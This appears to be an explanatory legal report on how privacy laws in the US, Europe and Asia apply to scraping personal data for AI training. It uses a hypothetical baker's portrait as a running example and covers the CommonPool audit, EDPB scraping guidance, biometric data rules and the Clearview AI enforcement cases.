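Where the act applies, the developer does not need consent for an ordinary portrait. It must say in its privacy notice that it trains on personal data, according to the state attorney general's guidance, *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company's use of AI* (Rosenblum, 2024). A developer that obtains another company's dataset may be a controller too, with the same duties as the original collector. A company that wants to train on personal data it already holds needs affirmative consent for this new use, and cannot make the training lawful by quietly rewriting its privacy notice.

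Sensitive data requires consent from the start. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Privacy Law FAQs for Businesses*, this includes data revealing religion, health, ethnic background or immigration status, biometric data that could identify someone, and any personal data of a child under 13. A caption adding that the baker has diabetes would therefore change the answer. Hong and colleagues go further and say that scraped children's data always needs consent, even if it was public. That is doubtful, because the definition of personal data excludes exempt public information, which therefore cannot be a child's personal data.

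The baker could have the portrait deleted, but he could not object to training itself. Public.Law's *ORS 646A.574* limits the right to opt out to targeted advertising, sale, and profiling for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. Since January 2026, the attorney general has been able to do so without first giving companies a chance to correct the violation.

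### Children's data in the United States

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to other services that know they are collecting data from a child under 13. These services need verifiable consent from a parent. Since a 2025 FTC rule change, they also need separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to another company for training AI.

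COPPA does little about scraping because it concerns information collected from children. If the photographer had posted a portrait of the baker's eight-year-old daughter, a developer that copied it would be collecting information about the girl from somebody else. In practice, it is hard to tell whether information was collected from a child or from somebody else. Hong and colleagues found children's faces in 14 of the 315 CommonPool samples they examined from websites that belong to COPPA certification programmes, but could not determine whether the information came from the children.

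Congress is considering further rules. In June 2026 leading House members agreed on a children's internet safety package with privacy and data broker provisions (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill*, 2026). On 1 September a House subcommittee advanced a separate Republican bill, choosing to require consent for data rather than ban social media (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026).

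### Whether public data should be exempt

Critics of the exemptions argue that people do not expect a disclosure in one setting to permit every later use. Mahoney argues that Californians share information with companies hundreds of times a day and seldom get a real chance to restrict it. The Assembly committee cites Daniel Solove's point that information can be accessible and still be obscure. A few hundred people might see the baker's portrait on the photographer's website, and most would forget his name. Once a company has copied the portrait into a searchable collection, anyone can find him. Consumer Reports warns in *SB 435 (Wahab) Defending Californians’ Privacy Act* (2026) that the clause on unrestricted disclosure could defeat the whole act, because anything a person tells one company might count as public unless they tell the company to keep it confidential. It asks for an exemption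 that matches people's reasonable expectations.

A coalition of business associations, whose argument the committee reproduces, replies that ordinary uses of published information depend on the exemption. It says that companies using a professional association's member directory or a conference's list of speakers, for example, cannot investigate years later how each name got there. The coalition adds that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive information that has lawfully become public, and that people who want to limit their audience can use privacy settings.

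The coalition is right about directories, but publishing and research would not necessarily be impossible without an exemption. The GDPR has no exemption for public data, yet newspapers, search engines and directories still operate in Europe by relying on legitimate interest and, for journalism, on special exemptions. However, a company may not know whether it has struck the right balance until a regulator or court disagrees, and this uncertainty would burden a small directory publisher more than a large AI developer.

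The American exemptions are flawed because they depend on how information became public and not on how it is later used. The same rule covers a customer who looks up the baker's opening hours and a company that trains an image generator on the baker's face. Hong and colleagues propose excluding indiscriminately scraped data from the exemptions unless the developer can show that the person clearly intended unrestricted reuse. Few developers could show this for a web-scale dataset, so the proposal would remove the exemptions from most current training sets but keep them for directories.

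California's more modest bill, SB 435, would have deleted the clause on unrestricted disclosure and the words "a business has a reasonable basis to believe". Mahoney says those words let a business escape the law by asserting a belief. This is overstated, because the belief must have a reasonable basis, and Hong and colleagues rely on the same words against scrapers. Deleting the clause on unrestricted disclosure would have mattered more, at least to the baker, whose portrait the act would probably then have covered. The bill stalled in committee in August 2026, according to CalMatters, and CSAC's *Legislative Update* describes bills that did not advance at that stage as "effectively dead".

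### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's structure when it left the EU, so the portrait is personal data there, whoever posted it. In December 2024, after consulting on generative AI, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator, found that legitimate interest was the only ground available for training on scraped data under current practices. The ICO regards scraping as high-risk, "invisible" processing because people do not know about it. It expects developers to explain why they could not use a less intrusive source, such as data that publishers collect openly and license. A developer that tells the public little about its training data will find it hard to pass the balancing test.

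The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made limited changes to the rules on training AI. It created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests that need no balancing test, but these concern matters such as crime, emergencies and the protection of vulnerable people, not AI training. The act also confirms that scientific research can be commercial. This may help a company studying a new training method, but routine product development still does not count as research. Researchers still need a legal ground for using personal data, and people keep their right to object.

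### China, India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea

In China, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 allows companies to use lawfully disclosed personal information without consent, but only within a reasonable scope. The person can refuse, and the company needs consent if the use would greatly affect that person's rights. Training on the baker's portrait may qualify, but the use is harder to call reasonable if the generator can imitate the baker's face. The 2023 rules on generative AI require consent or another lawful basis for personal information in training data. Since January 2025, companies have also had to delete or anonymise unnecessary personal information that their automated collection unavoidably picks up. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 address AI in general terms and leave these rules in place.

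India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not apply to data that people have made public themselves. If the baker had posted his own portrait, the developer could use it freely. Because the photographer posted it, the developer would generally need the baker's consent, as the act has no broad legitimate interest ground. This is nearly the opposite of California's result. The government issued the implementing rules in November 2025, and the main duties are due to start in May 2027.

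Brazil's data protection law covers public data and requires anyone who reuses it to consider the purpose and good faith of the original publication. Consent is unnecessary if people have manifestly made the data public themselves, and legitimate interest may cover other public data. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) suspended Meta's training on Brazilian users' posts, partly because objecting was too difficult. It lifted the suspension in August after Meta agreed to inform users better and make objecting easier. In September 2025, the government turned the ANPD into a full regulatory agency.

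Japan's law is more permissive. A business can collect ordinary personal information without consent if it specifies and announces its purpose, so the developer could use the portrait. Sensitive information, such as a medical history, generally requires consent unless the person or certain other sources, such as the press, have made it public. In 2023 the Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive information without consent. In January 2026 the commission set out plans to waive consent for some data used only to produce statistics, which would include data used for some AI development.

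In a July 2024 guide, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission accepted legitimate interest as a ground for training on public data. The developer's interest must clearly outweigh the person's rights, which is stricter wording than the GDPR's, and the developer must apply safeguards. The developer could probably use the portrait on these terms, and the baker could ask it to stop. The commission added guidance on generative AI in August 2025.

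The table gives the likely results for the portrait, assuming the baker lives in the place named and the caption reveals nothing sensitive.

| Law | Is public data covered? | Does the portrait need consent? | Can the baker object to training? | Who enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Mostly exempt; the portrait probably is | No | No | CalPrivacy and the attorney general |
| Oregon | Partly exempt; the portrait probably is not | No | No, but he can request deletion | Attorney general |
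| US children's rules (COPPA) | Only data collected online from children under 13 | Not applicable to an adult | Not applicable to an adult | FTC and state attorneys general |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No, if legitimate interest applies | Yes | ICO, which the 2025 act replaces with an Information Commission |
| China | Yes, with looser rules | Not within a reasonable scope | Yes | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration |
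| India, once the main duties apply | Not if the person published it | Generally yes | He can refuse or withdraw consent | Data Protection Board |
| Brazil | Yes | No, if legitimate interest applies | Yes, if the use breaks the law | ANPD |
| Japan | Yes | No | Only if the use is unlawful or likely to harm his rights | Personal Information Protection Commission |
| South Korea | Yes | No, if legitimate interest applies | He can ask for processing to stop | Personal Information Protection Commission |

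## Collecting and filtering data from the web

A developer in the EU that relies on legitimate interest must be able to show that it collects no more personal data than it needs. The EDPB explains how in its draft Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping. In mid-November 2026, after the consultation had closed, the EDPB's website still offered only version 1.0. The EDPB took a year to finalise its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which concern online platforms. At that pace, the scraping guidelines would be ready in the summer of 2027. According to IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, major changes to their structure are unlikely.

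### The procedure

The EDPB has also published a four-page summary with six minimisation steps, which Rijo (2026) covers in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*. In the full draft, the work runs roughly as follows:

1. Settle who is responsible for the scraping and for the later use of the data, and give any hired scraping firm documented instructions.
2. Consider whether synthetic data would do. If not, set precise collection criteria, such as language, topic or web domain, and make an inventory of the data they will bring in.
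3. Exclude sites used mainly by minors, sites that by their nature hold financial or location data, and sites that block scrapers.
4. Extract the remaining pages and store them.
5. During extraction, filter out personal data with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers.
6. Clean the result by removing duplicates, leftover page code and unneeded data. Where feasible, replace real data with synthetic data, anonymise it, or at least pseudonymise it.
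7. Record when and where each item was collected, check samples for errors, and publish the sources.

The collection criteria matter most, because a crawler can expand far beyond the addresses it starts with. If it is set to add every link it finds, a short list can grow to cover much of the web, leaving the developer with little idea whose data it is storing. Restricting the crawler to one domain prevents this. Developers also need to know what a site sends to their software. Some social networks send scrapers data that ordinary visitors do not see, such as timestamps and access statistics, and the EDPB suggests leaving such data out.

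Pattern filters use regular expressions, which describe the format of a piece of text. An expression for French mobile numbers might match ten digits that begin with 06 or 07. It finds most of these numbers in a fraction of a second, but it also matches order numbers in the same format and misses phone numbers written out in words. Names have no fixed format, so developers need other methods to remove them.

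For accuracy, the EDPB recommends official, well-maintained sources, such as a government registry, over outdated aggregators. This advice suits a system that answers questions about companies better than it suits the Lyon company's model, for which the company wanted forum posts with slang and bad temper. However, the law requires accuracy in relation to the purpose. A false accusation against a landlord does little harm as an example of how annoyed people write, but it harms him if the model repeats it, so the developer also has to consider what the model will produce.

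### Informing people

Article 14 of the GDPR covers personal data that a controller obtained from somewhere other than the data subject. The controller must tell the person, generally within a month, what kinds of data it has, where it got them and what it will do with them. It need not do so if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

To rely on that exception, the developer weighs the effort of informing people against how not being told would affect them. It does this once for the whole dataset, considering how many people are in it, how old the data is and which safeguards are in place. In one of the EDPB's two examples, the data consists of forum and social media posts that go back twenty years and contain no direct identifiers. The posts may concern millions of people whom the developer cannot contact, so it publishes a notice instead and leaves out pages on which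 people are directly identifiable.

In the other example, a developer wants to fine-tune a language model, which means training a finished model further for a narrower task. It collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people who share a professional jargon. The data includes their full names and email addresses, so the developer can write to them and is therefore required to do so.

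Most scraped data falls somewhere between these examples. A designer's résumé from 2016 may be one page among billions, but it has her email address at the top. A developer that leaves such pages in its dataset has a way of contacting people. Removing direct identifiers takes away that means of contact and provides the safeguard that supports the exception in the first example. The EDPB also warns companies not to use the exception routinely unless they process data for archiving, research or statistics. This warning is hard to reconcile with the first example, in which an ordinary AI developer relies on the exception for a very common kind of training data.

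The public notice must state the categories of data, the purposes, the legal ground and the sources, and describe the crawler. If a complete list of sources would take disproportionate effort, the developer lists as many as it can and explains what is missing and why. The EDPB considers it good practice to make the list searchable by web address and to give the dates of collection. The photographer could then at least find out whether a developer had visited her site, but the baker would first have to know that his portrait was on her site.

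### The CommonPool audit

In a June 2025 paper, Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool to find out how much personal data remained after filtering. The dataset's curators had not searched the captions for names or numbers. The auditors used the default settings to download the smallest official version, which contains a random 0.1% of the dataset (12.8 million of 12.8 billion samples).

The auditors used text recognition software to extract any words in the images, then ran Presidio, Microsoft's free tool for detecting PII, on this text and on the captions. Presidio combines regular expressions with a model that recognises names. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, but many of its detections were wrong. For example, it mislabelled random strings of digits as account numbers. The auditors therefore used Presidio and keyword searches only to find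 candidates, and counted only the documents and faces they had confirmed by eye.

Researchers found images of credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates in CommonPool. One social security number was in a military document that an account in the person's own name had posted on social media. CommonPool's copy came from a different image site, so deleting the original post would not have kept it out. Some photographs contained hidden location data from the camera. In a random subset of the images with location tags, 28.6% had exact coordinates, and about 6% of those also had a full name.

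To estimate the number of résumés, for example, the auditors ran a keyword search that produced 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. After discarding illegible, fake and irrelevant images, they had 805. They then looked for each person online, and counted a résumé only if a public profile or news item under the same name matched it on at least three points, such as employer, city and graduation year. That left 168. Most gave contact details, and some gave a birth date, a disability or a criminal record. Several contained information about other people, including referees and the applicant's children.

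The sample is a thousandth of the dataset, so the 168 résumés found in it correspond to an estimated total of about 168,000. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for sampling error, runs from 136,000 to 200,000, and the published figure of "at least 136,000" is its lower end. The interval probably understates the true number, because the search missed résumés without the expected keywords and the auditors left out everyone they could not find online.

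For faces, the auditors took 100,000 random images and compared the curators' detector, SCRFD, with Amazon's commercial Rekognition. Rekognition found a face in 1,445 images where SCRFD found none. The auditors checked all 1,445 and found real human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in 234. Scaled up, this gives 100 to 119 million images with human faces that the default settings leave unblurred. Of the 854 images, 52 came with a name and 48 showed a young child. Most of the missed faces were tiny, under 400 square pixels, so a stranger would struggle to recognise many of these people from the face alone. The missed faces were also darker on average and, according to Rekognition's unreliable age estimates, younger than the faces SCRFD detected.

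The audit has other limits. The text searches were mainly in English, and the auditors could not inspect images that had disappeared from the web by April 2025. The sample is large enough to estimate common items well, but not rare ones. Nearly all of these limits make the counts too low, so they do not weaken the finding that the curators' filters missed a great deal.

### Precision and recall

A detector's recall is the share of real faces that it finds, and its precision is the share of its detections that really are faces. According to Hong and colleagues, the curators of CommonPool tested both detectors before choosing SCRFD, perhaps because it was fast and free. The last two columns below follow from the first two.

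| Detector | Precision | Recall | Missed per 1,000 real faces | False alarms per 1,000 real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRFD | 75.87% | 90.53% | about 95 | about 290 |
| Rekognition | 86.09% | 93.75% | about 63 | about 150 |

In the audit, SCRFD detected faces in about a quarter of the images, equivalent to 3.2 billion in the full dataset. If its precision is 75.87%, about 2.4 billion of those images do show a face, and if its recall is 90.53%, it missed about 250 million more. This estimate is rough because scores for individual faces may not hold for whole images. The audit's lower figure is compatible with this estimate, since the auditors counted only images in which SCRFD found nothing and Rekognition, which also misses faces, found something. Even a detector with 99% recall would leave about 27 million images with unblurred faces.

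Developers can usually raise a detector's recall by making it more sensitive, but this also produces more false alarms. The tradeoff is worthwhile when blurring images, because a false alarm may only blur an object such as a doorknob. False alarms do more damage in text. A filter that deletes every ten-digit number also deletes product codes and scientific data, so a developer may choose to leave some telephone numbers in.

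### Robots.txt and opt-outs

A robots.txt file is a request that a crawler can ignore. Hong and colleagues call it legally unenforceable and note that critics have accused AI companies of running crawlers that ignore it. Under the EDPB's draft, a developer should leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping, whether through robots.txt, the newer ai.txt or a CAPTCHA. If the final version keeps this, ignoring the file will be hard to defend to a European regulator.

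Changing robots.txt also does not remove copies that crawlers have already made. Common Crawl respects the file, but the snapshots behind CommonPool end in 2022, and many sites began to block AI crawlers only in 2023. If the photographer changed her file in 2024, Common Crawl would stop making new copies of her site, but the old copies and the baker's entry in CommonPool would remain.

The photographer's new robots.txt file would not even stop the next developer from fetching the portrait. CommonPool's download script did not check robots.txt when the auditors examined it, and its developers cited practical reasons for this. The script respected only a tag that a server can attach to each image, so the photographer would have to tag every picture on her site. It also requested the whole image before acting on the tag, so she would still pay for the traffic.

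Refusing access at the server works better. In the audit, 19% of failed links failed because the server denied permission, though some of those images opened normally in a browser. One website that supplies about 0.4% of CommonPool, or some 50 million entries, now shows a login page. But the captions and earlier downloads remain, as they do when images are deleted. Hong and colleagues recommend that developers check robots.txt for the whole site at the time of download. The EDPB does not say whether a developer using an old crawl must do this. Such a developer should, because checking one file per site takes little work compared with downloading the images.

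The scraping industry objects to giving the file so much weight. In Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, Sally-Anne Hinfey, the scraping company's chief people and legal officer, argues that turning a rudimentary, thirty-year-old standard into a legal barrier will disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. She has a point about users, since the site's owner writes the file and a forum member who would happily share her posts has no say in it. A member who would refuse has no say either, which the draft already accounts for by not treating a missing file as consent. The worry about monopolies is more serious, because a platform that blocks everyone can still sell its users' posts to the one developer that can afford them. The American privacy group EPIC, by contrast, has urged the EDPB to go further.

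Opt-out registries are meant to give people a say in whether datasets include their data. Hugging Face works with a service by Spawning AI that lets people search CommonPool for their data and have it removed. LAION, the German nonprofit behind LAION-5B, offered a search tool for the same purpose and published an email address for removal requests. The search site is no longer accessible, although its software is still available. These arrangements help people who know that the dataset exists, find the right entry and ask before the developer they are concerned about has downloaded the dataset, but few people will manage all three. A good search tool also helps anyone gathering information about somebody else.

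The EDPB's proposed opt-out list would take effect before collection, so people would not have to get their data removed before others download it. However, they would have to supply details that identify them on the sites concerned, and the developer would have to protect the resulting list of people who value their privacy.

Even curators who are fully willing to remove data can delete it only from their own copy. In December 2023 LAION withdrew its dataset of five billion image links after a researcher, David Thiel, found child sexual abuse material in it. LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. By then developers had trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on parts of the original.

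### Filtering text and disclosing sources

The published filtering rules for open text datasets cover few kinds of personal data. FineWeb, a large collection of English web text that Hugging Face released in 2024, replaces email addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. It leaves telephone numbers in because the pattern for detecting them raised too many false alarms. FineWeb2, its multilingual successor from 2025, also covers only email and IP addresses. Dolma, a 2024 dataset by the Allen Institute for AI, also filters telephone numbers, and drops web pages that contain more than five such items. None of these filters removes names, so the tenant's complaint about her landlord would pass through all of them.

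Hong and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which removing some PII from the training data led language models to memorise more of what was left. Developers who filter their data therefore still have to test the model.

Companies that sell access to their models usually disclose much less about their data. The EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. In its template for this summary, the European Commission asks larger providers to name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by amount of content. The resulting list covers the big platforms but will hardly ever include a photographer's personal website. The EDPB asks for a list of sources that is as complete as possible, so a provider that only fills in the template may still fall short of the GDPR.

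In the United Kingdom, the Information Commission announced on 8 October 2026 that the largest developers had made commitments on data protection. It also published expectations for all developers of generative models, including on transparency. Jameson writes in *Mind the gap* that these expectations broadly match the EDPB's approach but differ in practical detail and in the documentation they require. Commitments to a regulator are useful, but they do not let outsiders count what a filter missed, as the auditors of CommonPool could.

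### Minimisation and general-purpose models

Critics of indiscriminate scraping can point to a concrete example from the audit. Hong and colleagues argue that no privacy officer could easily explain why a model that matches images with captions needs 136,000 résumés. The EDPB accepts the use of large volumes of data, but would still expect the developer to exclude the résumés beforehand if the model does not need them.

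Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) questions whether developers can do this. According to the commentary, the EDPB openly admits that a controller may not know what it has collected, but does not always adjust its demands accordingly. If a developer cannot identify all the personal data in a scrape afterwards, it can hardly do so beforehand. It could, however, scrape a small sample first, have people inspect it as the auditors did, and change its criteria before collecting the rest. The sample would not reveal every leaked passport, but it would show which sites contain many résumés.

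The dispute is also technical. In *SoK*, a review of minimisation methods, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) report doubts about whether large models can stay competitive with less personal data. They agree that privacy and performance conflict in the extreme case, since a model trained on no data would be completely private but useless. In less extreme cases, careful selection often improves a model and saves money. They distinguish between dropping whole examples and removing details within each example. Dropping half the portraits from a dataset protects only the people in those portraits, whereas blurring every face gives everyone a little protection.

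*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), which introduced CommonPool, compared image recognition models trained with and without filtering on a pool of 128 million samples. Without filtering, the model recognised 17.6% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test. The best filter kept 14 million samples, mainly those with fitting captions and with images similar to ImageNet's, and raised the score to 29.7%. The average over 38 tests also rose, from 25.4% to 32.3%. Both models took the same number of training steps, so the model trained on filtered data saw its examples several times. In a smaller experiment, discarding half the data at random cut the ImageNet score from 10.2% to 4.5%.

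So a developer can sometimes discard nine tenths of its data and get a better model. This undermines the claim that more data is always necessary, but it does not show that such a filter protects privacy. The curators selected for quality, and their filter may favor sharp portraits with accurate captions, like the baker's.

Hong and colleagues report that models trained with blurred faces did about as well on the benchmarks as models trained with visible ones. This matters legally because a developer with similar aims would struggle to argue that it needs the faces. The result would not apply to a portrait generator, which has to learn what faces look like, though even a portrait generator does not need the names of the people shown.

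General-purpose training can probably comply with data minimisation if developers run such tests for each kind of personal data and discard what makes no difference. An image model may need to learn the layout of a résumé, for example, but it could learn this from invented résumés. The EDPB asks for an assessment before scraping but does not require these tests. Without them, a regulator has little evidence that the data was necessary beyond the developer's word.

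## Handling faces, voices and other sensitive data

Legitimate interest may be enough for a developer to use the baker's name and town. To use details of his religion or health, or a numerical code that lets a computer recognise his face, the developer needs both a legal ground and one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR.

### When a photograph or recording becomes biometric data

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a photograph or recording becomes biometric data only after specific technical processing that allows or confirms a person's unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data only when the aim is to identify someone uniquely.

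The technical processing usually means computing an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Engineers train a network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. To identify a stranger, the software computes the list for a new picture and looks for the closest matches among its stored lists. A voiceprint is the equivalent for a voice recording.

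An image generator uses the baker's portrait to learn what faces, aprons and ovens look like. Ordinary training is not meant to distinguish him from other bakers, so the portrait generally does not become biometric data. It would if the developer used face recognition to sort the training pictures by person. Some tools that keep a face consistent across several generated pictures use an embedding from a recognition network, which brings them closer to processing biometric data.

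A face recognition index is clearly biometric, because it stores an embedding of each face to find that person again. In 2021 Hamburg's data protection authority ordered Clearview AI, an American company with such an index, to delete the code it had computed from the face of a man who had complained, but did not order it to delete his photographs.

Transcribing speech does not require identifying the speaker, but many transcription services also label the speakers in a meeting by computing voice embeddings and grouping similar ones. A service that compares these embeddings with stored profiles to display people's names is identifying them. Labels such as "Speaker 2" separate people only within one recording, so they probably do not count as unique identification, provided that the service deletes the embeddings afterwards.

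A voice cloner is the hardest of the four to classify. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that imitates a new voice from a few seconds of audio. It uses embeddings from speaker verification, the technology that checks a caller's identity. Such an embedding probably meets the definition of biometric data in Article 4 because it allows identification. Read literally, Article 9 would not apply, because the company computes the embedding to imitate the speaker rather than identify them. A careful company would still obtain explicit consent, because the embedding could be used to identify the speaker and the cloned voice could be used to impersonate them. The paper cites experiments in which synthetic speech got past the voice checks of WeChat and Amazon's Alexa.

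### The prohibition and its exceptions

A file that is not biometric can still contain special category data. A portrait may show a religious head covering, and a transcript may record a patient describing her depression.

Article 9 lists ten exceptions, most of which concern particular settings such as employment law, medical care and legal claims. Few of them are open to a company that scrapes the web. It cannot obtain explicit consent from people it has no contact with. The exception for scientific research requires a basis in EU or national law, and routine product development is not research. Legitimate interest is not on the list, so a developer can pass the balancing test under Article 6 and still breach Article 9.

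The remaining exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The Court of Justice read it narrowly in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), requiring that people have explicitly chosen to let an unlimited number of others see the data. A woman who writes about her cancer treatment on an open blog has probably done so. If instead her sister mentions the treatment in a forum, the exception does not apply, because the patient did not publish the information.

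Under the same judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. This is a serious problem for scrapers, because any large crawl contains such an item. The Lyon company can leave out the addiction support group, but someone on a travel board will ask whether an airline allows insulin in hand luggage. The company cannot know what the post contains before its software has fetched it, and even a program that looks for such posts to delete them has to process them.

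In its draft on scraping, the EDPB accepts that developers often cannot tell until afterwards whether they have collected special category data, and that they will probably collect some despite precautions. It adds that scraping such data is unlawful unless EU law justifies it, and it draws a possible justification from a judgment about search engines.

### From search engines to AI models

In *GC and Others*, four people asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. One link led to a satirical photomontage about a politician, and another to an article naming a man as a public relations officer of the Church of Scientology. Google refused, and the French data protection authority declined to intervene. France's highest administrative court then asked the Court of Justice whether the ban on processing sensitive data applied to a search engine.

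The Court held that the prohibition applies to search engine operators, according to its press release, *The prohibition on processing certain categories of sensitive personal data* (2019). But an operator is responsible for displaying a link to a page, not for the sensitive data that someone else put there. The prohibition therefore takes effect when a person asks for a link to be removed and the operator checks the request. The operator has to comply within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities".

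The EDPB's draft would let a developer benefit from this reasoning if it can show that four conditions hold:

1. Its processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine.
2. It processes special category data only incidentally, as an unintended remnant.
3. It is difficult or impossible to assess whether the material contains such data, and how much, and so to prevent its collection.
4. The developer takes measures within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities to prevent the data from spreading.

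A face recognition index fails the second condition because its operator processes biometric data on purpose. An image generator or a speech transcription system could meet it. The fourth condition requires at least the following measures, each of which has a weakness.

| Stage | Minimum measures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Set precise criteria, filter out special category data, and exclude certain kinds of site, such as those used mainly by minors | Sensitive remarks also appear on general sites |
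| After collection | Delete sensitive data immediately or as soon as it is found, including when a data subject makes a plausible request | Few people know that they are in the dataset |
| During development | Prevent extraction of sensitive data, test the model against privacy attacks, and filter its output | Tests can find leaks but cannot prove that there are none |
| After release | Monitor output constantly and block sensitive data that appears; consider unlearning when methods allow | A blocked answer leaves the model itself unchanged |

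The third and fourth conditions are hard to meet together. A developer with an excellent detector would struggle to argue that it could not assess its data, but if the detector is poor, it would be hard to show that the developer's measures work. Most developers are somewhere in between, and they would do best to publish the share of sensitive items their filters find in a hand-checked sample, which would be evidence for both conditions.

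#### Is a model enough like a search engine?

There are good reasons to doubt the Cologne court's analogy between training a model and running a search engine. The objection that Meta was building a product from copies, not linking to pages, applies to any developer. The Court of Justice also weighed the public's interest in finding pages against the rights of the person concerned, and training does not help anyone find a page. A duty that begins with a request may work for search results, but it comes too late for training because the post has already influenced the model.

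The judgment is also an uncertain basis for reasoning about models, because the Court never fully explained its result. European Law Blog's *GC & others vs CNIL and Google* (2019) points out that nobody has answered the question of which exception Google relies on when it processes sensitive data.

In the EDPB's defence, the Court's formula imposes greater duties on those with greater powers. Developers have more control over what they collect than search engines do, so the draft requires them to filter data before collection, which the Court did not require of Google. A model with good safeguards may also expose people less than a search engine does. According to the judgment, as published in the legal database CYRILLA, searching someone's name can give users "a more or less detailed profile" of that person. A well-filtered model should refuse to produce such a profile from sensitive data.

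This defence addresses disclosure, but Article 9 also prohibits collecting and storing the data, and the draft does not name an exception that would permit either. It also does not specify which similarities with a search engine are relevant. A developer that relies on the four conditions therefore takes a legal risk until the Court rules on training or lawmakers adopt the Digital Omnibus's proposed exception for leftover sensitive data.

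### Clearview AI in Europe

Clearview has no such defence, since it deliberately computes biometric data from scraped photographs. *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025), a British tribunal ruling, describes how its index works. Crawlers search the public web for faces. The company computes an embedding of each face, which it calls a facial vector, and stores it with the picture and related data. When a police officer uploads a photograph of an unknown person, the system returns the pictures with the most similar vectors.

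The results link to the pages where Clearview found the pictures. They can reveal a person's identity, relationships, and political and religious affiliations, as the American appeals judge Hamilton (2026) notes in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*. If the baker's portrait were in the index, someone could use a snapshot from a demonstration to find his name and shop.

Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had obeyed the order accompanying the fine. The Netherlands fined the company €30.5 million in a decision dated 16 May 2024 and issued four orders that effectively require it to stop its current operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). The Dutch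 authority compared the facial codes to fingerprints and found that Clearview could not invoke any exception to the prohibition, TechCentral.ie reports. It also found that the company did not cooperate when people asked to see their data. Clearview maintained that it served only intelligence and investigation services outside the EU, according to Fortune (2024).

Clearview AI has ignored its European fines, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. Because the company has no office in Europe, regulators there can seize little. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against the company and its managers. Austrian law makes some GDPR violations a crime, so executives could face prison and might have to avoid travelling to Europe. Despite PPC Land's title, a complaint is a request for prosecutors to act,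 not yet a charge.

#### The British appeal

The ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. In 2023 a tribunal held that the ICO had lacked the power to do either. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025 and sent the case back to the lower tribunal, which must still decide whether the fine was justified. In December 2025 Clearview got permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

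The dispute is about whether Clearview monitors the behaviour of people in the UK, since the law covers foreign companies whose processing relates to such monitoring. Williams and colleagues held that monitoring does not require a human watcher and can include automatically collecting and sorting data so that someone else can profile people later. They also held that the law covers a company if its processing relates to monitoring by its customers.

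The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, as Burt reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026). It also argues that its services to foreign governments fall outside the law. The charity Privacy International replies that only states can claim such an exemption, as Rijo reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026).

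The judgment will matter to other foreign companies that scrape European or British data without selling anything there. But even the Upper Tribunal's broad reading would not automatically cover a developer that trains a language model abroad, because training a model on millions of posts is different from profiling the people who wrote them.

### The Illinois act and the American settlement

Illinois lets individuals sue companies over their biometric data. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to inform people in writing and obtain a written release before it collects their voiceprints or scans of their face geometry. The act exempts photographs, but courts have generally applied it to scans made from photographs, and it has no exemption for scans made from publicly available ones.

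A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are higher. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that claimants need not prove any harm beyond the violation. In 2023 it held that every scan is a separate violation, which meant the restaurant chain White Castle could have owed more than $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints. In August 2024 the legislature changed the law so that a company that repeatedly collects the same person's biometric data by the same method owes damages only once. The total can still be large when a dataset contains a million faces.

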